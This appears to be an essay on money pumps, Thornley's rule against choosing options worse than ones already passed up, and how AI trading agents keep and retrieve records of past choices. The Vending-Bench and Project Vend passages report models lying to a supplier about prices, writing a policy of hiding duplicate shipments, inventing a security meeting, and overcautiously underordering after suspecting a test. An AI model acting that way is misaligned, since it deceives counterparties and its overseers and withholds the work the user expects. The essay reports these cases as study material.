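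Dougherty's own pump doesn't rely on backward induction. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. However much she has of each, she prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and some money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. If she accepts all three swaps, she ends up with one pint of each again and less money. If she refuses only the first, she ends up with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. She prefers the first outcome, because it gives her a pint of strawberry in place of a pint of vanilla and some money. She prefers to accept the first swap whatever she does about the other two, and similar comparisons favour accepting those. So she has a reason to accept each swap even though she can foresee the loss.

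Dougherty points out that the argument works only if Jones's ranking of the flavours does not depend on how much of each she has, and her choices do not influence one another. If accepting the first swap would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she is choosing between all three swaps and none, and she should refuse. Dougherty suggests that her choices are independent if her preferences stay the same and she bases every choice only on them. A model that consults a record of its past choices does not choose only on its preferences, so what it does on Thursday can depend on what it did on Monday. This lets it escape the pump, but does not answer Dougherty's question of whether it is rational to have such preferences at all.

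### Whether a lost option should still matter

Gustafsson's pumps against circles and gaps rest on an assumption he calls decision-tree separability. It says that whether an option is rational to choose at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Economists call a similar idea consequentialism, which Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, describes as ignoring the history in the decision tree. Thornley's rule violates decision-tree separability, since it forbids A− only because of an option that is no longer available.

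Gustafsson argued in his replies to Thornley that the assumption can apply to agents that remember everything, and so to systems with a record, because memory gives them no reason to act differently. When the model holds B and someone offers A−, it has no available option that it prefers to A−. The chance to keep A is a sunk cost, like the chance to buy the folding bicycle at $100. He argues in the book that if the model then accepts A−, its mistake was the first swap, when it gave up A, which it prefers to A−. In the second swap, it gave up only B, which it does not prefer to A−.

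He then uses the fact that the second swap is not irrational to build a stronger pump against gaps. The model holds A, and the exploiter makes up to four offers, moving to the next only if the model refuses. He offers to go away for $1, then to go away for $2, then to swap B for A, and finally to make the same swap for a $1 fee. Suppose the model is cautious, and avoids any course that might turn out worse than the alternative and could not turn out better. At the fourth offer it might take B with the fee, since it cannot rank that against A. To avoid this, it would accept B without the fee at the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between A with $2 less and B. The model cannot rank these either, so it might pay the $2. To avoid that risk, it pays $1 at the first offer to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

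Thornley's rule removes the risk. Once the model has refused to pay $1, it will not later pay $2, and once it has refused B, it will not later pay a fee to get B. It therefore has no reason to pay the first dollar.

Gustafsson grants that such a requirement would block his argument. He classes Thornley's rule as a form of resolute choice, an approach that Edward McClennen developed at length in 1990. A resolute agent sticks to a plan it has adopted even if it would not have chosen that way without the plan. Under what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, the agent sticks to the plan unless it prefers to leave it. He objects that it is hard to see why leaving would be irrational if the agent has no preference either way. He also told Thornley that avoiding money pumps cannot by itself justify the rule, because an agent could avoid them equally well by filling the gaps in its preferences.

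I think both objections succeed against the claim that rationality requires the rule.

Gustafsson's arguments do not show that a system that follows the rule will lose money. He asks which preferences are rational, so he needs only that the second swap be permissible. A developer wants to know whether the system will make that swap, and a system that follows the rule will not. Gustafsson also told Thornley that he does not see why consequentialism should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. It may be equally plausible for both as a standard of rationality, but whether it describes what an artificial agent does depends on how someone built the agent.

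The model could also fill gaps in its preferences by writing in its notes, for example, that it will always favour cargo bicycles. That would settle many choices in advance, perhaps against what the user would say if asked. Thornley's rule leaves the question open until an offer could lead to a loss. It is a separate question whether an agent that follows the rule ends up behaving as if its preferences were complete.

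Another argument against separability does not involve money pumps. Derek Parfit imagined a driver who finds a man stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if he can tell that the man will pay him once they reach town. By then, the man would gain nothing by paying. If he considers only what he can still achieve, he would not pay, so the driver leaves him in the desert. A seller who ships goods before payment is in a position like the driver's. A trading system that keeps the promises in its record may therefore get deals that a system obeying separability would not.

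The circular trader needs a more demanding kind of resoluteness, because it has to refuse things it prefers. Gustafsson considers several ways an agent might do this. It could act against its preferences, but he thinks this is irrational, because they already reflect everything it cares about. The plan may have served the agent's ends when it was adopted, but it no longer does once the agent prefers to abandon it. The agent could instead change its preferences to fit the plan, but he says the original preferences would still look irrational, so the argument against them would have succeeded. Or it could care about avoiding exploitation as an end in itself, which he regards as another way of caring about a sunk cost.

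The remaining possibility is that adopting the plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people can usually break their plans. He adds that the original series of offers did not include the option of binding oneself to a plan, and that this option could come at a prohibitive cost.

Binding software to the rule in advance is realistic. The program that passes the model's decisions to the marketplace can block any trade that breaks the rule, whatever the model prefers. A developer can install this check before the first offer arrives, when no exploiter can charge for it. The model's preferences would still be circular, so Gustafsson's criticism of them would still apply.

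### Chance events and lotteries

Some money pumps exploit neither circular preferences nor gaps in preferences, and Thornley's rule does not stop all of them. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing added to each, so her preferences violate independence, the axiom that adding the same chance of some third outcome to two options should not reverse the preference between them.

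Suppose she has a ticket that gives her a two-in-three chance of entering a coin toss for $3 million, and so a one-in-three chance of winning it. An exploiter tells her that if she reaches the toss, he will offer her $1 million to skip it. She knows she would accept, so keeping the ticket would now give her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than a one-in-three chance of $3 million. She therefore pays the exploiter a small sum to withdraw the offer. She could have avoided paying by planning to refuse the $1 million and then refusing it.

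Thornley's rule does not help her, because $1 million for certain is not worse than anything she has turned down. The economist Mark Machina offered a different solution in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). He argued that a risk someone has borne is used up but can still be relevant. By the time she reaches the coin toss, she has already faced a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. If that risk still counts, she can go on preferring the toss, as she did when she held the ticket, and the exploiter has nothing to sell her. A trading model could do the same only if its notes covered the risks it had taken as well as the options it had passed up.

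In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement they called maximal opportunism. Such a requirement matters because an agent can avoid every pump by never trading. They showed, more generally, that behaviour can meet both requirements and still satisfy none of the standard consistency assumptions. They had to combine maximal opportunism with two further conditions to get choices that fit a single ranking. So a trading system that never loses money to a pump may still make choices that fit no single ranking.

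Lotteries also raise a difficulty for agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose an agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and A+, a slightly better version of A. It has a gap between B and each version of A, and it tosses a fair coin whenever it has no preference. It ends up with A half the time, A+ a quarter of the time and B a quarter of the time. If it instead always moved on and then took A+ three times out of four, it would get B just as often and would get A+ in place of A. It should be willing to pay a small fee to commit to choosing that way.

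A list of rejected options cannot prevent this, because an agent that takes A at once has not yet rejected anything. The agent has to look ahead, compare whole plans, and discard any plan whose results it likes less than those of another. It can do so under Thornley's assumptions that it knows the offers in advance and reasons by backward induction. A trading model that does not know next week's offers cannot, even with a complete record of its past choices.

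The dispute is harder to settle when chance decides whether A+ is available. Suppose the agent can take A or toss a coin. On heads it may choose between A+ and B, and on tails it gets B. If it tosses and takes A+ on heads, it ends up with either A+, which is better than A, or B, which is separated from A by a gap. One might conclude that taking A is a mistake.

Thornley disagrees, and compares the options to careers. A is a career as an accountant, A+ is the same career with slightly higher pay, and B is a career as a musician. Scored for love of the work and then for money, A gets 0 and 10, A+ gets 0 and 11, and B gets 10 and 0. The agent is unsure how to weigh the two. It gives love a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and gives money the rest, and it prefers one option to another only if that option does at least as well at both ends of the range and better at one. An even chance of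 A+ or B averages 5 for love and 5.5 for money. If love gets a weight of 0.4, this lottery scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 5.3 and A scores 6. If love gets 0.6, the lottery scores 5.2 and A scores 4. Neither option does at least as well at both ends, so the agent prefers neither and can take A without choosing something it likes less.

Thornley also shows that an agent that adopted the opposing principle to avoid losses would end up with circular preferences. Under this principle, an agent must prefer one option to another if the first gives a better result on one side of a coin toss and, on the other side, a result that is either better or separated by a gap. It must then prefer B to a toss that gives B− on heads and A+ on tails. It must prefer that toss to A, and A to a toss that gives A− on heads and B+ on tails. Finally, it must prefer this last toss to B.

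## Writing, keeping and retrieving the record

These arguments assume that the model has accurate notes and reads the right ones before it chooses. At every offer, a working system has to log what the model accepts or refuses, recognise any option it has met before even when a seller describes it differently, retrieve the entries relevant to the present offer, and settle any conflict between old and new entries. The model then has to act on the result. Thornley's rule, which bars the model from choosing anything worse than an option it has passed up, protects the user only if every step works.

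### A policy that changes while the model stays the same

In *Memento-Skills* (2026), Zhou, Guo and colleagues describe an agent that gets better at tasks without any retraining of its language model. The agent keeps a library of skills, each a folder of instructions, prompts and code for one kind of task. When a task arrives, a program called a router picks a skill (read) and the model follows it (act). A judge compares the answer with the correct one, and the system updates the library (write). After a wrong answer, the system looks for the skill most responsible and rewrites it. It then tests the new version and restores the old one if the test fails.

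The agent's policy is the probability that it takes action a in situation s with memory M. Zhou and colleagues write it as

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

where the sum runs over the entries c in the memory. Here μ is the probability that the router retrieves entry c, and p is the probability that the frozen model takes action a after reading it. Retraining would change p. Writing to the memory changes M instead, which changes what the agent does even though p stays fixed.

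The same formula gives the added risk from imperfect retrieval. Suppose the trading model gave up A earlier, and an exploiter now offers it B. The model accepts B 5% of the time if it reads the note about A, and always if it doesn't. If the search finds the note nine times in ten, the model accepts with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145. If the exploiter makes the offer in ten different wordings and the outcomes are independent, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.855¹⁰, or about 79%.

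With Gemini-3.1-Flash as the frozen model, the agent correctly answered 38.7% of 342 test questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic problems. A version that retrieved and ran skills but never improved them answered 17.9%. On GAIA, whose questions call for web browsing and other tools, the scores were 66.0% and 52.3%. So a system's behaviour can change substantially while the language model's weights stay fixed. But most of the skills that the agent refined while practising on GAIA went unused in the test because no test question was similar enough, which fits the opposing side's complaint that a record helps only with what it covers.

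The agent had two advantages that a trader may lack. Zhou and colleagues trained the router, which is a small neural network, so some weights in the system changed. The judge also had the correct answers, which don't exist for a swap of bicycles. Each swap in a money pump looks like a success when judged alone, because the model got something it preferred at a price it was willing to pay. A system that scored its skills one trade at a time would therefore give higher scores to the skill that was losing money.

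### What to log, and under what name

The log must record refused offers as well as completed trades. In the pump where the exploiter first offers to go away for a fee, a trader who follows Thornley's rule never trades, and only its refusals protect it. If the log leaves them out, it stays empty, and the rule has no record from which to bar any option. The trader can then foresee that it would end up with B, so it pays the fee.

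If the software saves notes only at the end of a session and the session crashes after a trade, the trade stands but is missing from the record. It is safer for the software to write the entry before it sends the acceptance and mark the entry complete afterwards.

Next, the system has to recognise an option when it comes back. Suppose the model turned down "folding bicycle, $100", and a seller later lists what may be the same bicycle as a "compact hinged-frame commuter cycle" at $110. If the software treats it as new, nothing in the record bars the model from choosing it. The exploiter writes the listing, so they can word it to avoid a match.

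Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, measured how much a change of wording can hurt a search. They searched 46 short documents listing things that people like, using questions such as who likes a given item. When they replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, a standard method that matches keywords, fell by more than 89%. The score of Qwen3 Embedding, which is meant to match by meaning, fell by 38.9%.

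A trading system can avoid some of this by logging serial numbers, or a fixed set of fields such as type, condition and price. But someone still has to decide which differences count. If the fields are too coarse, the software will refuse a working bicycle because the model once refused a broken one. If they are too fine, it will treat a repainted bicycle as a different item and won't apply the rule.

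### Finding the entry that matters

Many systems search their records with embeddings. A neural network turns each entry and the query into a vector, a list of d numbers. The search returns the k entries whose vectors are closest in direction to the query's.

Weller and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions, d, limits which sets of entries a search can return. Suppose a record has n entries and every set of k entries is the right result for some query. Suppose also that each entry in the right set must score at least 2γ higher than any entry outside it. Then

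d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from n. The reason is that two different sets need queries that lie some distance apart, and a space with few dimensions has room for only so many of them.

With 100 entries, sets of two and γ = 0.1, the bound is only 4 dimensions, and large embedding models have thousands, so the proof gives no reason to expect problems with one household's notes about bicycles. With 10,000 entries and sets of 1,000, the bound is 1,354, which is more than most web-scale search uses. The proof doesn't cover methods that give each entry several vectors, and it doesn't identify which sets a given search will miss.

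The experiments are more worrying for a small record. In principle, 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 documents, but none of the embedding models reliably found both of the right ones even in their top 20 results. With 50,000 documents, the models struggled to find even 20% of the right ones in their top 100. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents at once, it answered all 1,000 questions correctly. A system with a short enough record should probably skip the search and put the whole record in context.

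Searching by similarity doesn't suit Thornley's rule anyway. When someone offers B, the rule bars it because of the entry about A, an option the model prefers to B, and the two may have little in common. If the user needs a way to get to work, A could be a bicycle and B a monthly train pass, and a search for "train pass" might not return the entry about the bicycle.

Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem with skills, because two skills can share vocabulary but do quite different things. They trained their router on whether a skill was the right tool for a request. Its first choice was appropriate in 58% of cases, compared with 53% for an ordinary embedding search and 29% for BM25. But the agent solved 80% of the tasks with the trained router and 79% with the ordinary search, so the model must often have managed without an appropriate skill. A trading model can't make up for a bad search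 this way, because its general knowledge may help it bargain but doesn't include what it has previously turned down.

### Old entries and new ones

Suppose the notes from March say the user wants a bicycle for shopping, and the notes from May say she has changed jobs and wants one she can take on the train. *StaleBench* (2026) tests how a search handles several versions of one fact. Each version mentions the same person or thing as the question, so they all match it about equally well. On real-world facts, the search returned an outdated version 53% of the time.

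A system can store a new fact correctly and still answer wrongly because its search does not retrieve it. *SAGE* (2026) traced 39 errors on questions about updated facts and found this cause in 36. One question was about the latest health of a man whose condition had fallen from excellent to poor. The search missed that entry and returned an older one, about an improvement from good to excellent, and the model answered that his health was highly positive.

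*TEPA* (2026) proposes a separate step that deactivates a memory once newer evidence supersedes it. Most memory systems leave this step implicit. For a model that trades, the step can make the money pump possible again. When the model swaps A for C, "the user owns C" supersedes "the user owns A". If the software then deactivates everything about A, the record no longer shows that the model gave A up, and the exploiter can sell the model B. The software can replace the entry for what the user owns now, but it has to keep the history of offers.

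But some of that history goes out of date. Once the user wants to take her bicycle on the train, her refusals from March are a poor guide to what she would refuse in May, and enforcing them could rule out a good bicycle. If each entry includes the reason for the refusal, the software can stop enforcing it when the reason no longer applies.

### Acting on what the record contains

A model may read the right entry and still not act on it. *STALE* (2026) tested models with 1,200 questions about 400 situations in which new information invalidated an old memory. Models that could recognise a memory as outdated did not necessarily apply the update. Questions that assumed the old information was still true were especially likely to mislead them. If the notes say that the user sold her car, a seller who offers "new tyres for your car" could mislead the model in the same way. The results improved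 substantially when the system resolved conflicts as it wrote to memory, before any question arrived.

The model that ran the shop in Anthropic's Project Vend had trouble sticking to its own decisions. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The model conceded the point and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It may not have saved the plan in its notes, or it may have read the plan and still given a discount when a customer asked for one.

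A developer could enforce Thornley's rule with a separate program that blocks any trade the record rules out. This would prevent the second of these failures, because a customer who persuades the model to make such a trade cannot change what the program blocks. The program would still depend on receiving accurate and complete entries.

### Three sessions at once

The user might run several sessions in parallel to save time. Suppose she owns one A, one B and one C, and three sessions with no shared record each manage one of them. The model has the same circular preferences as before and will pay 1 to swap an item for one it prefers. An exploiter offers the first session C in exchange for A, the second B for C, and the third A for B, and all three accept.

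The user again owns one of each and has lost 3, although no session made more than one trade or any visible mistake.

Shared notes would not have helped if each session read them at the start and wrote to them at the end, because all three would have read the notes before any had written anything. The software has to make the sessions take turns, so each checks the record, trades and writes the result before the next one checks.

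Even then, a list of single items is not enough. Suppose the first session trades the user's A for a C. The second may not take B, because the user has given up A, which the model prefers to B. But the third may trade her B for an A, because the model prefers only C to A, and nobody has passed up C. The user now owns one A and two Cs, and has paid 2. She has less money than when she started, and her B has been replaced by a C, which the model ranks below B.

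The record therefore has to show everything she owns. She passed up the set of A, B and C when she made the first trade. The third swap would leave her with a set that the model ranks lower, so the rule bars it. This assumes that the model's ranking of two items doesn't depend on what else she has, as with Jones's ice cream.

### Decision theory for agents that forget

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein asked in 1997 what a rational agent should do if it cannot remember its earlier choices. Their best-known example is an absent-minded driver going home. He gets a payoff of 0 if he leaves the motorway at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he passes both. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

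If the driver must do the same thing at every exit, his best plan is to keep driving, which gets him 1. But suppose he reaches an exit and thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving then seems to be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon the plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he has learned nothing unexpected.

He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein argued that he may still want to change the plan once he is on the road. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that at any exit he controls only what he does there. Given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, the chance that he is at the first is 3/5, and leaving and continuing both have an expected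 payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

On either view, no plan can fully make up for what the driver loses by forgetting. With a note that read "passed one exit", he would get 4. A frozen model without notes is in much the same position, because if two offers in a series look the same to it, it must respond to both in the same way, or with the same probabilities.

A second line of work is about belief. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers answer 1/2, and others 1/3.

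In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against the answer 1/2. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins her $15 on tails and loses her $15 on heads. Each time she wakes, she accepts another that wins her $10 on heads and loses her $10 on tails, which looks fair to someone who is 50% confident in heads. She loses $5 either way, because on heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. The bookmaker needs no information that she lacks, because he can sleep and wake on the same schedule and offer the same bet whenever he wakes. If Beauty's confidence in heads is 1/3, she would want $20 on heads for every $10 she risks on tails. She would then gain $5 on heads and lose $5 on tails, so the loss is no longer certain.

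An agent whose beliefs are coherent at each moment can still be certain to lose over a series of bets if it forgets making them. If its beliefs take into account that it may repeat bets it has forgotten, they can sometimes replace a record.

Beauty may also avoid the loss if she treats her choice as evidence of what she does on other awakenings, as evidential decision theory recommends. Accepting the $10 bet then means that she probably accepts it twice if the coin landed tails. At 50% confidence, the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so she refuses. This reasoning does not protect her in general. In 2015 Vincent Conitzer devised a variant of the problem in which, he argued, an agent who reasons this way accepts bets that lose for certain, whether her answer to the original problem is 1/2 or 1/3. Without memory, then, whether she avoids a sure loss depends on her decision rule as well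 as her beliefs.

None of this helps the circular trader, because its preferences conflict even when it remembers everything. The driver and Beauty have consistent preferences and lose only because they forget.

### Models that run shops

The nearest thing to a long test of such a system is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on Project Vend. A model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500, and is scored on its final bank balance. The model has tools for taking notes and setting reminders, and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to swap the goods.

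GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol at $14,428, Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235. Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Claude Opus 5, which made $11,182. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

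Andon Labs describes this as a test of long-term coherence, by which it means staying on task and running the business well over a long period. A low score therefore need not come from inconsistent preferences. The best performers used their tools at a steady rate all year and found good prices. All the models have the same kinds of note-keeping tools, so the large gaps between their scores suggest that performance depends a good deal on the model using the notes.

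Andon Labs also says that models misremember prices all the time. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched it. A trader's log should therefore separate a counterparty's claims from what the trader has checked. A record can also make bad conduct consistent, as when Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

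Things other than the notes also carry over from one run to another. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth on a benchmark. The model recalled a paper about the benchmark and suspected that it was taking a test. When a supplier went out of business, the model took this for a trap. Although its record contained no instruction to be so cautious, it placed only small orders and so missed the wholesale prices.

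Project Vend's real customers soon learned to press for concessions. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, employees persuaded the model to give out numerous discount codes, and others then used those codes to get their own quoted prices reduced. The model also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. After a period of claiming to be a person, it wrote in its notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, and it used this meeting to explain its behaviour to employees.

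For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, but did not train either to run a shop. Anthropic also improved the record by giving the model software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, and by ensuring it could always see what it had paid for each item in stock. Under new procedures, the model had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, and it could now collect payment before placing an order.

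Losing weeks became rare for the business. Anthropic says the forced procedures were among the most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory. This supports the view that a system can trade better without new beliefs in its weights. But the changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic also credits better prompts, and the staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts, which may have helped too.

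Adding a second model helped much less. Anthropic made it the shopkeeper's chief executive and let it approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. A checker that uses the same judgment can make the same mistakes, which is another reason to leave the last step to a program.

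The shopkeeper was still easy to fool. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular option, and the shopkeeper believed him. Outsiders who can get a false claim into the record can mislead every later session that reads it, even if the model follows its notes faithfully. Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it started with $1,000 and went broke buying things including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

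## Correcting inconsistent answers at decision time or by training

Even with a complete record and a program that blocks forbidden trades, the model still has to judge whether the option on offer is worse than something it has passed up. If that judgment changes with the wording of the question, the program will block a trade on Monday and allow the same trade on Thursday, even though the record has not changed.

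### How stable the judgments are

The software can question the model in two ways. It can ask how much the user would pay for each bicycle and subtract the sellers' prices, or it can show the model both offers and ask how much one price would have to change before the user no longer cared which bicycle she got. Suppose the model estimates that she would pay $140 for the folding bicycle and $200 for the cargo bicycle, and the sellers want $100 and $150. Under the first method, the software buys the cargo bicycle because it is the better deal by $10. If the model answers the second question by saying that the cargo bicycle would have to be $15 cheaper, the software buys the folding bicycle instead.

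Ford, Bahk and colleagues compared the two methods in six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026). They gave each model a short description of a user's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, asking each question 15 times in separate calls. They then looked for a single set of dollar values that would reproduce the average answers, assuming that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price.

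No model passed. Five of the six failed in all nine combinations of domain and user, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. Even the best-fitting values typically differed from the average answers by 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels, which had a different set of questions. Depending on the model, the two methods gave reliably different answers in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and reliably favoured opposite offers in one to six of the 48 comparisons (six for Claude Opus 4.8).

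Asking again does not help, because the disagreement is between average answers. Breaking a comparison into smaller ones does not help either. In four test cases, Ford and colleagues went from one offer to another through a chain of small changes and added up the answers. For every model, chains of 8 or 16 steps ended further from the direct answer than chains of 2. A developer should therefore keep to one form of question, though nobody knows which form comes closer to what the user wants. The test also assumed that the user had no binding budget, whereas the furniture seller has one. It had no human answers for comparison, and people's stated prices also shift with the framing of a question.

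Models do better when they only have to choose. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve of them in June 2026 on pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns vary. The model had to reply with one letter. Before a model produces a token, it computes a score u for every token it might produce, and the probability of token i is

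P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and τ is a setting called temperature. At low temperatures the model nearly always produces the token with the highest score. Economists have long used the same formula to describe people whose choices are partly random, with u as the utility of each option. For the seven models with public weights, the study could read the scores directly. For the other five, it estimated the preferences mostly from repeated answers.

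All twelve models rejected portfolios that were worse in both respects. On a scale where 1 means no circular preferences, four models scored 1 and the lowest, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 0.857. Their answers depended much more on which other portfolios were offered. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the first two changed the odds between those two in every model, although it should not have. On a similar scale for independence from the extra option, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. The extra option mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another, not which one it preferred, so the effect matters when two offers are nearly tied, and an exploiter who writes the listings can look for such cases.

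These scores are probably better than a trading model's would be. Many models favor whichever option comes first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and cancelled out this bias before looking for circular preferences. A trading model usually sees an offer once, in an order that the seller may control, though its software could ask twice, once in each order. The models in the study had to answer without reasoning first, and some, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024.

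A model's stated principles are a weaker guide to its choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions and then put them in specific situations. One question was whether people prioritize looks over money when choosing a partner. The model then had to play Peter and choose between Veronica, who earns $90,000 and looks average, and Flora, who earns $70,000 and is very attractive. Between the general questions and the situations, the rate at which a model favoured a principle shifted by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this shift is not inconsistency, because a model can believe that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose Veronica.

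A cleaner test compares a model's bets with its own stated probabilities. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, took open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, asked seven models how likely each event was, and then had them bet against the site's odds. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. A model might reasonably move its belief toward the site's odds after seeing them and bet less, but it should not move past those odds and bet on the other side. Most of the models could bet correctly in simple cases such as a fair coin.

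The bets did agree with one another. When Pal and colleagues changed how the model should value its winnings, the directions of its bets in the two versions correlated at about 85% to 90%. So these models had a fairly stable betting policy, which their separate stated probabilities did not explain. Software that corrects only the stated probabilities could leave the bets unchanged.

### Whether next-word prediction causes the circles

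If circular preferences follow from the way language models produce text, better training will not remove them. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that they do. A model asked to choose between A and B works out which answer is the more probable continuation of the text, not which option is better for it. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, from best to worst, and 0.2 each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. The rankings that put A above B add up to 0.6, so when asked about A and B, it answers A. The probabilities also add up to 0.6 for B over C and for C over A. If the model always gives the most probable answer, its preferences are circular, even though none of the individual rankings is. Majority votes can be circular for the same reason.

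Goldstein's claim that this will happen whenever a model spreads its probability over enough rankings is too strong. Suppose a model picks its favourite from A, B and C with odds of 3 to 2 to 1, then picks its second choice from the remaining two with the same relative odds. All six rankings have some probability, and none has more than a third. Yet A beats B with probability 3/5, B beats C with probability 2/3 and A beats C with probability 3/4, so the most probable answers form the ranking A, B, C. A model behaves like this, however many options there are, if its score for each option stays the same whichever pair it sees. The high transitivity scores in the portfolio test are what one would expect from such a model. They are hard to reconcile with a guarantee of circles, although Goldstein leaves open how often circles would arise in practice.

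His argument is stronger against a system that samples its answers at random. With the odds above, three separately sampled answers form a circle one time in five. The software can avoid these circles by always taking the most probable answer.

Goldstein also assumes that a model gives equal probability to answers that mean the same thing. For example, the probability of "yes" to "is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" to "is A not true?". The results on willingness to pay suggest that present models don't meet this assumption. If a model met it but divided its probability among several valuations of two bicycles, its average answer about the difference in value would equal the difference between its average answers about each bicycle, because averages are additive. Ford and colleagues found that these two quantities differ. Those inconsistencies therefore have a source that Goldstein's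 argument leaves out, and training might reduce it.

Goldstein makes an exception for single conversations, where the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. If the text already shows that the model prefers A to B and B to C, a capable enough model can give nearly all its probability to "A" when it has to choose between A and C. Goldstein calls the result a context agent and expects it to disappear when the conversation ends. Gu and colleagues started a new session for every prompt because, they say, models often try to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

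But models can still be inconsistent when their earlier answer is in view. Pal and colleagues asked their models whether a patient had diabetes, given some of the patient's measurements, and revealed the rest in the next turn of the same conversation. They used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the new probability should have been, given the model's earlier probability and its estimates of how likely the new measurements were in patients with and without diabetes. The typical gap between this and the model's actual answer was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For six of the seven models, the answer with all the measurements predicted the diagnosis less well than the answer with only some of them.

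A record that stores earlier answers and puts them in the next session's context would let Goldstein's context agent persist beyond a single conversation. He sees a risk in this. A reliable record would prevent people from using money pumps to take resources away from powerful AI systems if those systems ever turned against them, and he suggests that short conversations may be safer because they leave people able to do so.

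### Correcting the answers without changing the model

Some of the incoherence comes from using only a model's most probable answer, and software can remove that part by averaging. In another of Goldstein's examples, events A and B cannot both happen, and a model is unsure which of three forecasts is right.

| Forecast | Probability that it is right | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
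| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Average answer | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

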